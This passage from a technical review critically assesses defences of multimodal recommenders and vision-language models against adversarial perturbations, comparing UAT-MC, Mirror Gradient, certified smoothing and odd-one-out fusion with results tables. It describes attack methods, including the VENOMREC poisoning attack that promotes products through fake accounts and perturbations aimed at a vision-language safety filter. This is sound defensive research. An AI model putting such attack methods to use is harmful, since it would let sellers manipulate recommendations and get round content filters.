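5. In the min phase, update the recommender's weights to lower $L_{\text{BPR}}+\lambda L'_{\text{BPR}}+\beta\|\Theta\|$, where $\Theta$ stands for the weights.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attack gives to alignment, and $\lambda$ sets how much the recommender learns from perturbed items. Xian and colleagues tried values of up to 10 for each. Their description of the max phase also multiplies the BPR loss by $\lambda$, but their algorithm listing does not. This difference could change the relative weight of the alignment term by up to a factor of ten.

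UAT, which is UAT-MC without the alignment term, is close to AMR with text added. Each starts from a trained model, perturbs both items by the full budget along a normalised gradient, and trains on clean and perturbed versions together. UAT serves as the shared-loss baseline, and the alignment term in UAT-MC adds explicit coupling.

Raising the BPR loss pushes the score of $i_-$ up, which resembles promoting an item, and the score of $i_+$ down, which resembles attacking a competitor's product. Training on both covers demotion as well as promotion, which is reasonable when the designer does not know the target.

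However, the conflict between users largely disappears in this training step. The algorithm as listed draws one user at a time, so different users cannot pull the image and the text in different directions. In practice, programs process examples in batches, and Xian and colleagues report a batch size of 2,048 for their recommenders. With 7,037 baby products, the average product is the preferred item only 0.29 times per batch. Popular products may appear several times, but the unpopular ones that the attack promotes will usually appear once or not at all.

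This need not make the training weaker. A seller has to find one change that works on many users, but training that handles users one by one can find the worst change for each. For the same loss and budgets, separate changes do at least as much total damage as any single change applied to everyone. A defence that works against the per-user attack therefore does not have to resolve the disagreement between users that motivated UAT-MC.

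### What does the cosine measure?

The alignment term compares the directions of an image gradient and a text gradient by taking their cosine, which requires both to have the same number of dimensions. On the Amazon data, Shang and colleagues' image features have 4,096 dimensions and their text features have 384, so the term has to compare gradients at a later layer, after the model has converted both kinds of features to vectors of the same size. Xian and colleagues use 64-dimensional vectors inside the recommender but do not specify the layer at which they take the cosine.

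Equal size does not make the directions comparable. VBPR's score takes the dot product of the user's image vector with only the item's image vector, and of the user's text vector with only the item's text vector. If both of a user's vectors are $(1,0)$, the two gradients for an item point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1.

If we now rotate all the user and item text vectors by 180 degrees, every dot product stays the same, and so does every score and recommendation. Each text perturbation, rotated the same way, also keeps its size and effect. But the user's text vector is now $(-1,0)$, and the cosine between the image and text gradients is −1. A 90-degree rotation would make it 0. The cosine therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so a low value does not show that the perturbations conflict.

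The argument changes if a recommender adds the converted image and text vectors and compares the sum with a single user vector. The modalities then share one space, so rotating only one of them would change the recommendations. But for any one user, the gradients with respect to both converted vectors are multiples of that user's vector, so their cosine is always 1 and they are already aligned.

The Co-Attack paper avoided this problem by measuring the angle between two perturbations' effects on ALBEF's combined embedding, since both effects moved the same vector. The equivalent in a recommender would be to compare the lists of score changes that the two perturbations cause across users. Rotating a modality's internal coordinates doesn't change those lists.

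Xian and colleagues show how the cosine changes for one baby product during a PGD attack on VBPR. When the attack includes the alignment term, the cosine rises higher and the product reaches more users' top 50 sooner. The plotted values lie between about 0.65 and 0.85, or angles of roughly 50 to 30 degrees, so even without alignment the gradients for this product point in broadly similar directions. Unrelated vectors of 64 numbers would usually have a cosine between −0.25 and 0.25, so something in the architecture or the training probably links the two spaces in their implementation. Such a link would make the cosine less arbitrary, but gradients this similar make the product a poor example of a conflict.

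### The cost and effect of alignment

To follow the alignment term, the attack has to know how a change to a perturbation would alter the gradients themselves. This requires differentiating the loss a second time. With $H$ for the matrices of second derivatives, the image's part of the calculation is

$$\nabla_{\Delta_v}\cos(\Gamma_v,\Gamma_t)=H_{vv}\,\frac{\partial\cos}{\partial\Gamma_v}+H_{vt}\,\frac{\partial\cos}{\partial\Gamma_t}$$

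Automatic differentiation can compute these products without building the full matrices, but it needs another backward pass through the model. Xian and colleagues give the extra computation for alignment as $O(d)$, where $d$ is the embedding's length, but this covers only computing the cosine and leaves out differentiating it. The overhead is therefore larger than $O(d)$, though the total may still be of the same order as ordinary adversarial training, as they say. If a program skipped the second differentiation by treating the gradients as constants, the alignment term would have no effect on the perturbations.

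For VBPR, the cosine term may have no effect even with the second differentiation. VBPR's score is linear in the item's features, so for a single user, perturbing the item can change the lengths of the image and text gradients but not their directions. The cosine between them is therefore constant, and its gradient with respect to the perturbations is zero.

The cosine can vary if several users in a batch share the item, because the perturbation changes each user's weight. It can also vary if perturbed items feed into the user's vector, as they can in MMGCN. Yet Xian and colleagues report that alignment produced some of its largest robustness gains on VBPR, where this mechanism should be weakest. On undefended models, adding alignment to the attack made little difference. On baby products, for instance, it raised the hit rate of the PGD attack on VBPR from 4.111% to 4.143%.

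### Fusion as a filter

In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to coordinate image and text changes. They study recommenders built on multimodal language models, which process product pictures and descriptions together through attention layers. They argue that if an attacker alters only the picture, the unchanged description keeps the combined representation close to its original meaning. If both change in the same direction, the description no longer has this effect, and fusion strengthens the attacker's signal.

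VENOMREC is a poisoning attack. The attacker controls some user accounts and posts altered pictures and text, which the recommender later learns from during fine-tuning. The attack first takes popular products in the target's category, for example from a public bestseller list, and averages their combined image-text embeddings to obtain a destination $z^\star$. It then tries to minimise

$$1-\cos\big(\phi(\tilde t,\tilde v),\,z^\star\big)$$

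where $\phi$ is a publicly available model that stands in for the recommender's own encoder, and $\tilde t$ and $\tilde v$ are the altered text and image.

The search alternates between modalities. It uses attention to select the words and image regions that most influence the combined embedding, alters the image features within a budget, and then replaces words one at a time. It rejects replacements that make the text fit the image much less well. After each round, it recalculates the attention, because a change in one modality can alter which parts of the other matter most.

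VENOMREC measures where the image and text changes together move the combined embedding. It never compares an image direction with a text direction, so it avoids the problem with UAT-MC's cosine, which depends on the coordinates inside each modality.

Guan and colleagues report an average exposure score of 0.73 for promoted products in the top 20 recommendations, 0.52 higher than the strongest competing attack. But they describe the competing attacks as single-modality baselines, and the anchor argument is mainly a reason to alter both inputs. An attack that moved the image and the text towards $z^\star$ separately would also remove the anchor, so a comparison with such an attack is needed to show how much the alternating search adds.

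The filtering effect also depends on how the recommender combines its inputs. In VBPR, an unchanged description adds the same amount to a product's score whatever happens to the picture, so it cannot correct the picture's contribution. Attention layers can make the influence of each input depend on the other, so an attacker can gain more by coordinating changes to both. Guan and colleagues' argument is therefore more plausible for recommenders based on language models than for VBPR. Their experiments test poisoning attacks, not evasion attacks such as those UAT-MC is meant to stop, so they do not show whether the argument holds there.

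## Does aligning gradients make recommenders more robust?

Adversarial training makes multimodal recommenders far more robust to promotion attacks, but there is only weak evidence that aligning image and text gradients makes them more robust still. In the experiments by Xian and colleagues, the alignment term helped a great deal in two of six comparisons and made little difference in the other four. The experiments also don't show that coordinating the perturbations caused the improvement in those two.

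### Two clear gains in six comparisons

Xian and colleagues tested VBPR and MMGCN on Amazon data for baby products, sports goods and clothing. In each dataset, they randomly chose 100 products with only five recorded interactions and attacked them one at a time after training. They used FGSM and ten-step PGD, each with and without the alignment term, and limited each perturbation to 10% of the embedding's length.

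They trained each recommender in three ways: without adversarial examples, with UAT (the shared-loss baseline), and with UAT-MC.

The main measure is the attack gain, the percentage by which an attack increases the number of users who have the target product in their top 50. The table gives the gain under PGD with alignment. It also gives the number of users who have the average target product in their top 50 after the attack, calculated from the reported hit rates.

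| Model and dataset | Gain: UAT | Gain: UAT-MC | Users: no defence | Users: UAT | Users: UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby products | 294% | 149% | 806 | 477 | 300 |
| VBPR, sports | 13.7% | 10.3% | 2,591 | 10 | 9 |
| VBPR, clothing | 898% | 27.7% | 566 | 123 | 15 |
| MMGCN, baby products | 9.3% | 8.6% | 665 | 100 | 101 |
| MMGCN, sports | 25.5% | 19.1% | 207 | 16 | 15 |
| MMGCN, clothing | 149% | 122% | 3,598 | 14 | 13 |

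The percentages can make small differences look large, because few users see these products before the attack. On the sports data, VBPR without a defence shows the average target to about 9 users before the attack and 2,591 after it. UAT lowers the number after the attack to 10, so the alignment term can only reduce it by about one more user, out of 35,598. With MMGCN on baby products, UAT-MC has a lower gain than UAT, but slightly more users have the product in their top 50 after the attack because more had it there before.

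The differences for VBPR on baby products and clothing are much larger. Compared with UAT, UAT-MC keeps the average target item out of the top 50 recommendations of about 176 more users on baby products and 108 more on clothing.

One of the paper's other results is probably a mistake. For MMGCN on sports under FGSM without alignment, the main results give UAT-MC a gain of 0.00%, compared with 7.01% for UAT. The appendix gives 6.38% for the same test and 0.00% for an attack with a quarter of the budget.

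### A slightly stronger attack, a much stronger defence

If UAT-MC works because alignment produces more damaging perturbations, adding alignment to an attack should make the attack noticeably stronger. On models without a defence, alignment increased the number of users that PGD reached by only 0.4% to 1.6%, and the number that FGSM reached by 0.1% to 3.4%.

In the paper's tests on baby products, FGSM against undefended VBPR gains 288% with a budget of 7.5% and 479% with a budget of 10%. Alignment raises the 479% to 486%. If the gain kept rising with the budget at the same rate, an attacker could get that improvement by increasing the budget from 10% to about 10.1%.

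The alignment term helps the defence as much as a training budget nearly 50% larger would, but helps the attack only as much as a budget about 1% larger. FGSM gains 283% against UAT with a training budget of 10%. Against UAT-MC, it gains 413% when the training budget is 5% and 233% when it is 7.5%, so UAT-MC would need a budget of roughly 6.8% to match UAT. On clothing, FGSM gains 522% against UAT-MC with a training budget of 5%, less than the 819% it gains against UAT with 10%.

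Small improvements to the attack, accumulated over thousands of training steps, don't seem to explain UAT-MC's robustness. If they did, a recommender trained with UAT should be especially vulnerable to aligned perturbations, because it has never trained on them. But adding alignment to PGD raises its gain against the UAT-trained VBPR only from 294.15% to 294.25% on baby products. On clothing, the gain rises from 879% to 898%, which is far too little to account for UAT-MC's 28%.

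The alignment term may instead act as a form of smoothing. Its gradient depends on how the loss curves, so it turns the perturbations away from the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training on these perturbations might flatten the loss around each product, as methods such as Mirror Gradient aim to do without coordinating modalities. Researchers could test this by reversing the sign of the alignment term, so that the attack pushes the two gradients apart, or by replacing its gradient with a random direction of the same size, but Xian and colleagues report neither test. If either change improved robustness as much as alignment does, coordination would not be the cause.

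Both large gains are on VBPR, where the alignment term should have almost no effect because the score is linear. But Xian and colleagues describe VBPR as based on a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. If their version has a nonlinear layer, the term could have an effect.

### How much depends on tuning?

The results depend heavily on the alignment weight $\alpha$ and on $\lambda$, the weight of perturbed products in training. Xian and colleagues report the gain of PGD with alignment for eleven values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 10. The last column counts the values at which PGD with alignment beats UAT.

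| Model and dataset | UAT | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=10$ | Values that beat UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby products | 294% | 324% | 207% | 153% | 10 of 11 |
| VBPR, sports | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.3% | 55.5% | 1 of 11 |
| VBPR, clothing | 898% | 903% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 10 of 11 |
| MMGCN, baby products | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 3 of 11 |
| MMGCN, sports | 25.5% | 21.8% | 19.1% | 23.6% | 4 of 11 |
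| MMGCN, clothing | 149% | 129% | 128% | 137% | 11 of 11 |

For VBPR on sports, more alignment makes the recommender steadily less robust, and UAT-MC beats UAT only with the smallest weight. For MMGCN on baby products and sports, the results show no clear trend. On sports, for example, the gain rises from 19.1% to 32.1% when $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 2, a change about twice as large as UAT-MC's reported advantage over UAT.

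The best evidence for the alignment term comes from VBPR on clothing. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the gain from 903% to 15%, and every larger value also does far better than UAT. The term clearly seems to have an effect here, but the gain triples as $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 10, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether UAT and the run with $\alpha=0.1$ just trained badly.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters just as much. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowers the gain for VBPR from 245% to 5.7% on clothing and from 701% to 14.7% on sports. Xian and colleagues don't report which $\lambda$ they used for UAT. A fair comparison would try the same ten values for both methods.

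This could account for all of UAT-MC's advantage with MMGCN on clothing. The reported model appears to use $\lambda=6$, which gives a gain of 128% when $\alpha$ is 1. With $\lambda$ at 5, 7, 8, 9 or 10, the gain is between 146% and 162%, about the same as UAT's 149%.

In all four comparisons where UAT-MC has only a small advantage, its reported result is the lowest in the paper's tests of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Choosing the best of 20 noisy results would favour UAT-MC if UAT's result was chosen from fewer. The paper calls its results averages but doesn't report standard deviations or the number of training runs, so differences of one or two users per product may be due to chance.

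### What UAT-MC gives up in accuracy

UAT-MC noticeably lowers accuracy relative to UAT only in the two cases where it makes the recommender much more robust. Xian and colleagues measure accuracy with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant products appear near the top of a user's ten recommendations. For VBPR on baby products, it is 0.0270 without adversarial training, 0.0264 with UAT and 0.0253 with UAT-MC. On clothing, the corresponding scores are 0.0211, 0.0189 and 0.0184. In the other four comparisons, UAT and UAT-MC differ by at most 0.0001.

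Losing another 3% of accuracy on clothing may be worthwhile to protect 108 of 123 users per product. But a designer can also trade accuracy for robustness without aligning gradients, by raising $\lambda$ or the training budget. To tell whether UAT-MC offers a better trade-off, researchers would need to train models with both methods at many settings and compare their robustness at the same accuracy.

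The paper plots this trade-off only for UAT-MC. The accuracies in these plots differ from those in the main results, although the attack gains match exactly. For example, the plotted NDCG values for VBPR on baby products end at around 0.0245, below the 0.0253 in the main results. The plots may use validation data, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A recommender can also become more robust by relying less on pictures and descriptions. *Beyond Modality Harmony* (2026) shuffled the image features of up to 30% of items. This did not affect the accuracy of LayerGCN, which learns only from users' interactions and uses no images. FREEDOM, which gives images a weight of 0.1, lost at most 0.8% of its accuracy. The same test would show whether UAT-MC makes VBPR less dependent on product content than UAT does.

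### Would the defence survive other attacks?

All of Xian and colleagues' attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could make the defences seem more robust than they are. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a simple form of masking, in which models that classify ballot marks became so confident that the computer rounded some gradients to zero. This stopped the attacks without making the models secure. The attack on recommenders has a similar weakness, because its sigmoid is nearly flat for users whose top 50 the product is far from entering.

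Tuning can make gradient masking worse. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, researchers have found that certain hyperparameters cause masking in TRADES, a well-known adversarial training method, and make it seem more robust than it is. Xian and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ while measuring robustness with gradient attacks, so they could have favoured settings that mask gradients.

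Some of the results are reassuring. If the gradients were misleading, PGD could be weaker than FGSM, but it never is in the main results. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that multi-step attacks defeated APR, an older defence that trains recommenders on single-step perturbations. UAT and UAT-MC also train on single-step perturbations, but they are much more robust to ten-step PGD than models without a defence.

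But for MMGCN on clothing, the advantage of alignment shrinks as the attack gets stronger. When the attack doesn't align gradients, UAT-MC reduces the gain from 76% to 29% under FGSM, but only from 148% to 119% under PGD. An attack with more steps or random starting points might shrink the advantage further.

A gradient-free attack such as SPSA would be a better check. SPSA estimates the gradient by measuring the loss after small random changes to the input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used it on a range of classifiers and found it weaker than PGD on all but one type. That type turned out to mask its gradients. Similar tests are possible for recommenders. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) attacked recommenders through product images without access to the model, and Guan and colleagues choose their image changes by trying several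 candidates and keeping the best.

Sellers also can't edit embeddings directly. According to *Modality-Independent Graph Neural Networks with Global Transformers for Multimodal Recommendation* (2024), the published text features for these Amazon datasets come from each product's title, description, category and brand. An attacker would have to change that text or the product's picture, and either change might move the embedding by more than 10% or in directions that training did not cover. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) found that even combining AMR with an adversarially trained image network did not protect recommendations from altered product images.

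For text, *PACT* (2026) provides a more realistic test. It defends news recommenders against headlines rewritten to promote an article. Even when the rewriting attacks were retrained against each defence, PACT still outperformed the other defences in all six combinations of attack and recommender. Xian and colleagues also compute new attacks for each model, but never turn them into real text.

### An independent test with real edits

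In *Beyond Covers and Titles* (November 2026), Wang, Cao and colleagues tested their own implementation of UAT-MC against edits that a person could actually make. They studied short-video recommenders, which have to rank new uploads before anyone has watched them. Their attack adds captions or stickers to a video's cover, changes its colours, crops it and adds hashtags to the title. It needs only the recommender's rankings, not its gradients. It also simulates the compression and resizing that a platform applies to uploads. This processing nearly eliminated the effect of an attack that changed individual pixels.

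The table shows results for a recommender that uses the cover, the title and frames from the video. The attack gain is how many percentile points an edited video rises in the rankings for users with unrelated interests. The last column gives the rise when the team replaces half of the video with popular footage that these users like, a change that a good recommender should detect.

| Training | Attack gain | Gain with unfamiliar edits | NDCG@10 | Rise with new footage |
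|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | 17.9 | 0.0475 | 9.8 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 19.5 | 0.0413 | 19.3 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 18.9 | 0.0304 | 24.6 |
| Uses video frames only | 0.0 | n/a | 0.0210 | 23.6 |

UAT-MC nearly halves the attack gain, averaged over three training runs. Gradient masking can't explain this because the attack uses no gradients. With UAT-MC, the attack raises the share of targeted users with the video in their top 500 to only 3.4%, compared with 12.8% without a defence. But UAT-MC lowers accuracy by 13%, and it doesn't reduce the gain when the edits use keywords and fonts that Wang and colleagues held out.

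The version of AMR in this test perturbs the features of both the cover and the title without an alignment term, so it is close to UAT. With the same budget of 0.1, it removes much more of the attack gain than UAT-MC but also lowers accuracy by 36%. Both defences make the recommender respond more to the video itself, and with AMR it responds about as strongly as a recommender that never uses the cover or title. This suggests that both defences gain robustness partly by making the recommender rely less on the inputs they perturb, and that AMR does this more than UAT-MC.

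In another comparison, Wang and colleagues used both methods, with a budget of 0.02, to train a recommender that uses only the cover and title. Accuracy was almost the same, with an NDCG of 0.0390 for AMR and 0.0388 for UAT-MC. The gain was 30.4 with AMR, 30.2 with UAT-MC and 32.0 without a defence. Alignment made no meaningful difference here, but neither method provided much protection, so there was little room for one to outperform the other.

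The test may also understate how well UAT-MC can protect a recommender. Wang and colleagues tried two values of $\alpha$ but kept $\lambda$ at 1, the value that gave the least robust recommender in all six of Xian and colleagues' tests of $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ might have protected the video recommender better, but would probably have reduced its accuracy further.

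## Can multimodal models be made robust without coordinating the perturbations?

Several methods make multimodal models more robust without coordinated perturbations, but the papers introducing them don't compare them with coordinated adversarial training under the same attack and budget. The methods also defend against different threats, from a changed character in a caption to a sensor under an attacker's control. Their scores therefore can't show which is best, or whether any of them could replace MAT or UAT-MC.

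### Hardening each encoder separately

CLIP's image and text encoders are separate, so a designer can harden each one without the other. FARE does this for images. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, which does the same for text. LEAF trains a text encoder $g$ to give a slightly altered text $t'$ nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP encoder $g_0$ gave the clean text $t$:

$$\min_g \sum_t \max_{t'} \big\|g(t')-g_0(t)\big\|^2$$

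The attack can change one character. It tries putting a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. During training, it rejects edits that create a new English word, such as turning "bear" into "beer". Without this rule, the embeddings of different class names moved closer together, and CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was 65.5% instead of 72.6%.

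The table shows accuracy for each combination of encoders. In the news test, CLIP matches a news story to a picture that represents its topic. The image attack has a budget of 2/255, and the text attack changes one character.

| Hardened encoder | Photographs: clean | Photographs: image attack | News: clean | News: text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
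| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each hardened encoder protects its own modality, and the two work well together. But every test alters only one input, so the results don't show how robust the pair is when an attacker alters both. The paper acknowledges that jointly optimised attacks might still succeed but does not study them.

For geometric reasons, hardening each modality separately should help against such attacks. If an attacker can rotate the image embedding by at most $a$ degrees and the text embedding by at most $b$, the angle between them can grow by at most $a+b$, however well the attacker coordinates the changes. Reducing $a$ or $b$ lowers this limit.

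The remaining rotations can still add up. Suppose a photograph and its caption start 60 degrees apart, and the attacker can rotate each embedding 10 degrees away from the other. Altering one input lowers their similarity from 0.50 to 0.34, and altering both lowers it to 0.17. A wrong caption with a similarity of 0.25 to the altered photograph would rank below the right caption in the first case and above it in the second.

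In LEAF's own measurements, the text embedding can still move a long way. On COCO captions, the worst single-character change lowered the average similarity between the clean and altered text embeddings to 0.56 for the original CLIP (a rotation of about 56 degrees) and 0.87 for LEAF (about 30 degrees). However, the attack maximized movement in any direction, and only part of that movement may take a caption away from its photograph.

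Hardening both encoders lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy on 13 other image datasets from 71.6% to 66.3%. Training the text encoder takes fairly little compute. LEAF's attack took 3.2 seconds for 128 texts, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a more thorough attack, and training with it gave almost the same robustness after one pass through the data. Training the text encoders required one GPU, compared with eight for the image encoders.

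Searching for damaging character edits improved robustness more than choosing edits at random. With FARE's image encoder in place, training on random edits raised accuracy under the text attack from 44.5% to 54.4%, about half of LEAF's full gain. In the experiments with MAT, however, random word edits worked nearly as well as adversarial ones. The difference may come from the type of edit or from the test, since MAT was tested against an attack on both inputs.

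The paper compares LEAF with FARE and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid unsafe content, but not with MMCoA or MAT. A direct test would apply the same coordinated attack, with the same pixel and character limits, to separately hardened encoders and to a CLIP trained on altered image-text pairs. The result would apply only to models that process images and text entirely in separate encoders. ALBEF also has shared layers, which can amplify small changes that the separate encoders let through.

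### Flat minima in recommenders

Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror Gradient*, make recommenders more robust without perturbing any input. Most of their training steps are ordinary ones, which move the model's weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss $L$. Every third step is a "mirror" step, which moves the weights downhill and then a shorter distance back uphill. With learning rate $\eta$ and step scales $\alpha_1>\alpha_2$, the weights change by approximately

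$$-(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,\eta\,\nabla L\;-\;\tfrac12\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\eta^2\,\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$$

The left-hand term is ordinary training, and the right-hand term moves the weights towards places where the gradient is small. Zhong and colleagues argue that this leads to flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

An attacker changes the inputs rather than the weights, but Zhong and colleagues use an inequality implying that, for a given input, a small gradient with respect to the weights also limits the gradient with respect to the input. Smaller input gradients should weaken any small attack, whether or not it is coordinated across modalities. VARMAT's penalty is based on the same idea.

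This argument has two gaps. The inequality applies to a single input, but training uses the average gradient over a batch, which can be small when large gradients from different users cancel out. Small gradients also don't limit the cross-modal term, through which coordination could help an attacker.

Zhong and colleagues tested robustness with random disturbances instead of attacks. They either added random noise to the recommender's embeddings or inserted machine-written captions into about 1% of product descriptions. The table shows how much recall fell on the Amazon baby-products data.

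| Recommender | Disturbance | Ordinary training | Mirror Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3 | Random noise | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| FREEDOM | Random noise | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| MMGCN | Inserted captions | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| GRCN | Inserted captions | 4.5% | 2.3% |

An attacker's change can do much more damage than random noise of the same size. In a vector of 64 numbers, about an eighth of a random change typically lies along the gradient, so to first order the worst change is about eight times as harmful. Halving the damage from noise is therefore weak evidence that a model resists promotion attacks.

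Mirror Gradient improved accuracy on clean data, raising recall for all eight multimodal recommenders on each of three Amazon datasets, by 6% to 10% on average. A mirror step computes two gradients instead of one, so training needs a third more gradient computations for the same number of steps, although training often finished in fewer steps.

The closest thing to a comparison with adversarial training is a test that adds Mirror Gradient to AMR, which perturbs only images. On Pinterest data, the share of test images that reached the top five was 13.5% for VBPR, 14.0% with AMR and 14.6% with AMR and Mirror Gradient together. These scores are on unperturbed inputs, and the test doesn't include Mirror Gradient alone. Xian and colleagues didn't compare Mirror Gradient with UAT-MC, although it would have been a useful control for the possible smoothing effect of the alignment term.

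In *SGBD*, Srivastava and Wu extend Mirror Gradient with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient after moving the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, so that training avoids minima with steep sides. They also replace the separate image and text features with a combined feature from BLIP or BLIP-2, which they expect to filter out irrelevant details. A mirror step now needs three gradients.

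The noise test on baby products gave mixed results. For a recommender called DualGNN, recall fell by 14% with ordinary training, 10% with Mirror Gradient and 3% with the new training method. For another, DRAGON, the most accurate version combined the new training with BLIP-2 features. Its recall fell by 26%, from 0.0439 to 0.0325, which is almost the same as the 0.0322 that DRAGON scored under noise with ordinary training and features. Better features improved clean accuracy here but gave almost no advantage under noise.

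Srivastava and Wu did not test any attacks. Their results on clothing are unreliable because, for two of the three recommenders, most of the figures are identical to those for sports goods.

### Guarantees against every allowed attack

A certified defence proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. The proof covers coordinated attacks, so the designer does not have to search for them.

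MMCert, the voting method by Wang and colleagues, is one such defence. They tested it on RAVDESS, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each vote uses a random sample of 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. When an attacker could replace any 8 frames in each modality, MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of clips. Randomized ablation, an older method that samples from a single pool of video and audio frames, guaranteed it for none.

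With 10 altered frames in each modality, MMCert's share also dropped to zero, because Wang and colleagues used only 100 votes per clip. The guarantee requires the winning emotion to lead by about 78 percentage points at 8 frames and about 93 at 10. Even if all 100 votes agree, they establish a lead of only about 83 points at the required 99.9% confidence. A thousand unanimous votes would establish a lead of about 98 points, but would take ten times as much computation.

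MMCert also lets the designer protect one modality more than another. In tests on road scenes with paired colour and depth images, the guarantee was stronger when each sample contained fewer elements from the modality that the attacker could alter more. Smaller samples are less likely to include an altered element, but they give the model less information. Wang and colleagues set MMCert and randomized ablation to have similar clean accuracy, so their comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy either method loses relative to a model that uses the whole input.

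The attacker in this test may change a few frames completely but must leave the rest untouched. In the tests of MAT, the attacker may change every pixel slightly. That would count as altering every element of the image, so MMCert's guarantee would not apply. Wang and colleagues compare MMCert only with randomized ablation, not with adversarial training.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify robustness against a threat closer to the one in MAT's tests. Their attacker can make a small change to the whole image, bounded in $\ell_2$ norm, and add a few tokens to the end of the text. The defence makes 10,000 copies of the input, with random noise in the image and random replacements among the added tokens, and counts how often the model gives each answer.

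One paper proves that a robustness certificate for the image and one for the text do not, in general, combine into a certificate for both inputs. Each certificate assumes that the other input is clean, so the paper's method instead calculates the worst case when both inputs are perturbed at once.

They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter based on a vision-language model, using memes whose picture and text are harmless separately but hateful together. On 100 memes for which at least one method gave a guarantee, certifying the image alone covered an average image change of 3.99, and the joint method covered 3.76 along with one added token. Certifying the text alone covered an average of 3.26 added tokens, and the joint method covered 3.07. The guarantees nearly disappeared when the attacker could add five tokens or more.

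An MMCert-style defence certified none of these memes. Random sampling breaks up the combination of picture and text that makes a meme hateful, so the model flagged too few samples as unsafe. Therefore, for models that depend heavily on interactions between modalities, the choice of noise matters as much as covering both inputs.

Joint certification took about 500 seconds per meme on a high-end GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. The filter must flag an input if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe. This low threshold makes it easier to guarantee that hateful memes stay flagged, but it could produce many false alarms. Delattre and colleagues report that smoothing lowers accuracy on clean inputs, mainly because of the noise in the text. Their coordinated attack, which alternated between image and text, broke none of the guarantees. They did not compare the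 method with an adversarially trained filter.

### Leaving out the altered modality

If an attacker controls only one of several sensors, a model can try to identify the altered input and ignore it. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* does this for models with three modalities. A small "odd-one-out" network compares their features and estimates the probability that each modality has been altered, or that none has. The model also has four ways of fusing the features. One uses all three modalities, and each of the others leaves one out. The final features are a weighted sum:

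$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the result of one way of fusing the features, and $o_i$ is the probability that it is the right one. If the camera image looks inconsistent with the two depth maps, most of the weight goes to the fusion that leaves out the camera.

Training uses PGD or word replacement to alter one modality at a time, and updates only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers. The gated model learns how much weight to give each modality and trains on the same kind of attack. The table shows accuracy for the action and sentiment tasks, and average precision for cars. The last column gives the score of a model that never uses the attacked modality.

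| Task and attacked input | Standard fusion | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, picture | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Car detection, camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Film-review sentiment, text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The design of the fusion layers greatly improved robustness here, even without coordinated perturbations. The attacks used full knowledge of the odd-one-out network, so the improvement doesn't depend on keeping the defence secret.

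The effect on clean scores was small. The odd-one-out model scored 31.4 on actions, 90.6 on cars and 82.0 on sentiment, compared with 30.2, 93.5 and 79.8 for standard fusion. For car detection, only 3.3% of the model's parameters needed training on altered inputs, but for kitchen actions, the fusion layers contained about 65% of the parameters. The paper doesn't include a fully adversarially trained model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much robustness is lost by training only part of the model this way.

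The defence fails if the attacker alters two of the three modalities. The odd-one-out network can flag only one altered input, and every available fusion includes at least one of the two. For example, if the attacker alters the camera image and one depth map, the fusion that leaves out the camera still includes the altered depth map.

Coordination could make this worse. If the attacker removes a car from both altered inputs, those inputs agree with each other and conflict with the clean depth map. The model may then ignore the depth map, the only input that still shows the car. Separately computed changes would be less likely to agree in this way.

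A model could instead have a separate fusion for every set of modalities that might be clean, which would mean seven fusions for three modalities instead of four. It would still need a way to tell which of two conflicting groups to trust, and it would have no clean modality to use if all three were altered. Even when only one modality is attacked, a model with just an image and its caption has trouble knowing which to trust, because disagreement alone doesn't reveal which one the attacker changed. The paper limits its method to models with at least three modalities and leaves attacks on several modalities at once to future work.
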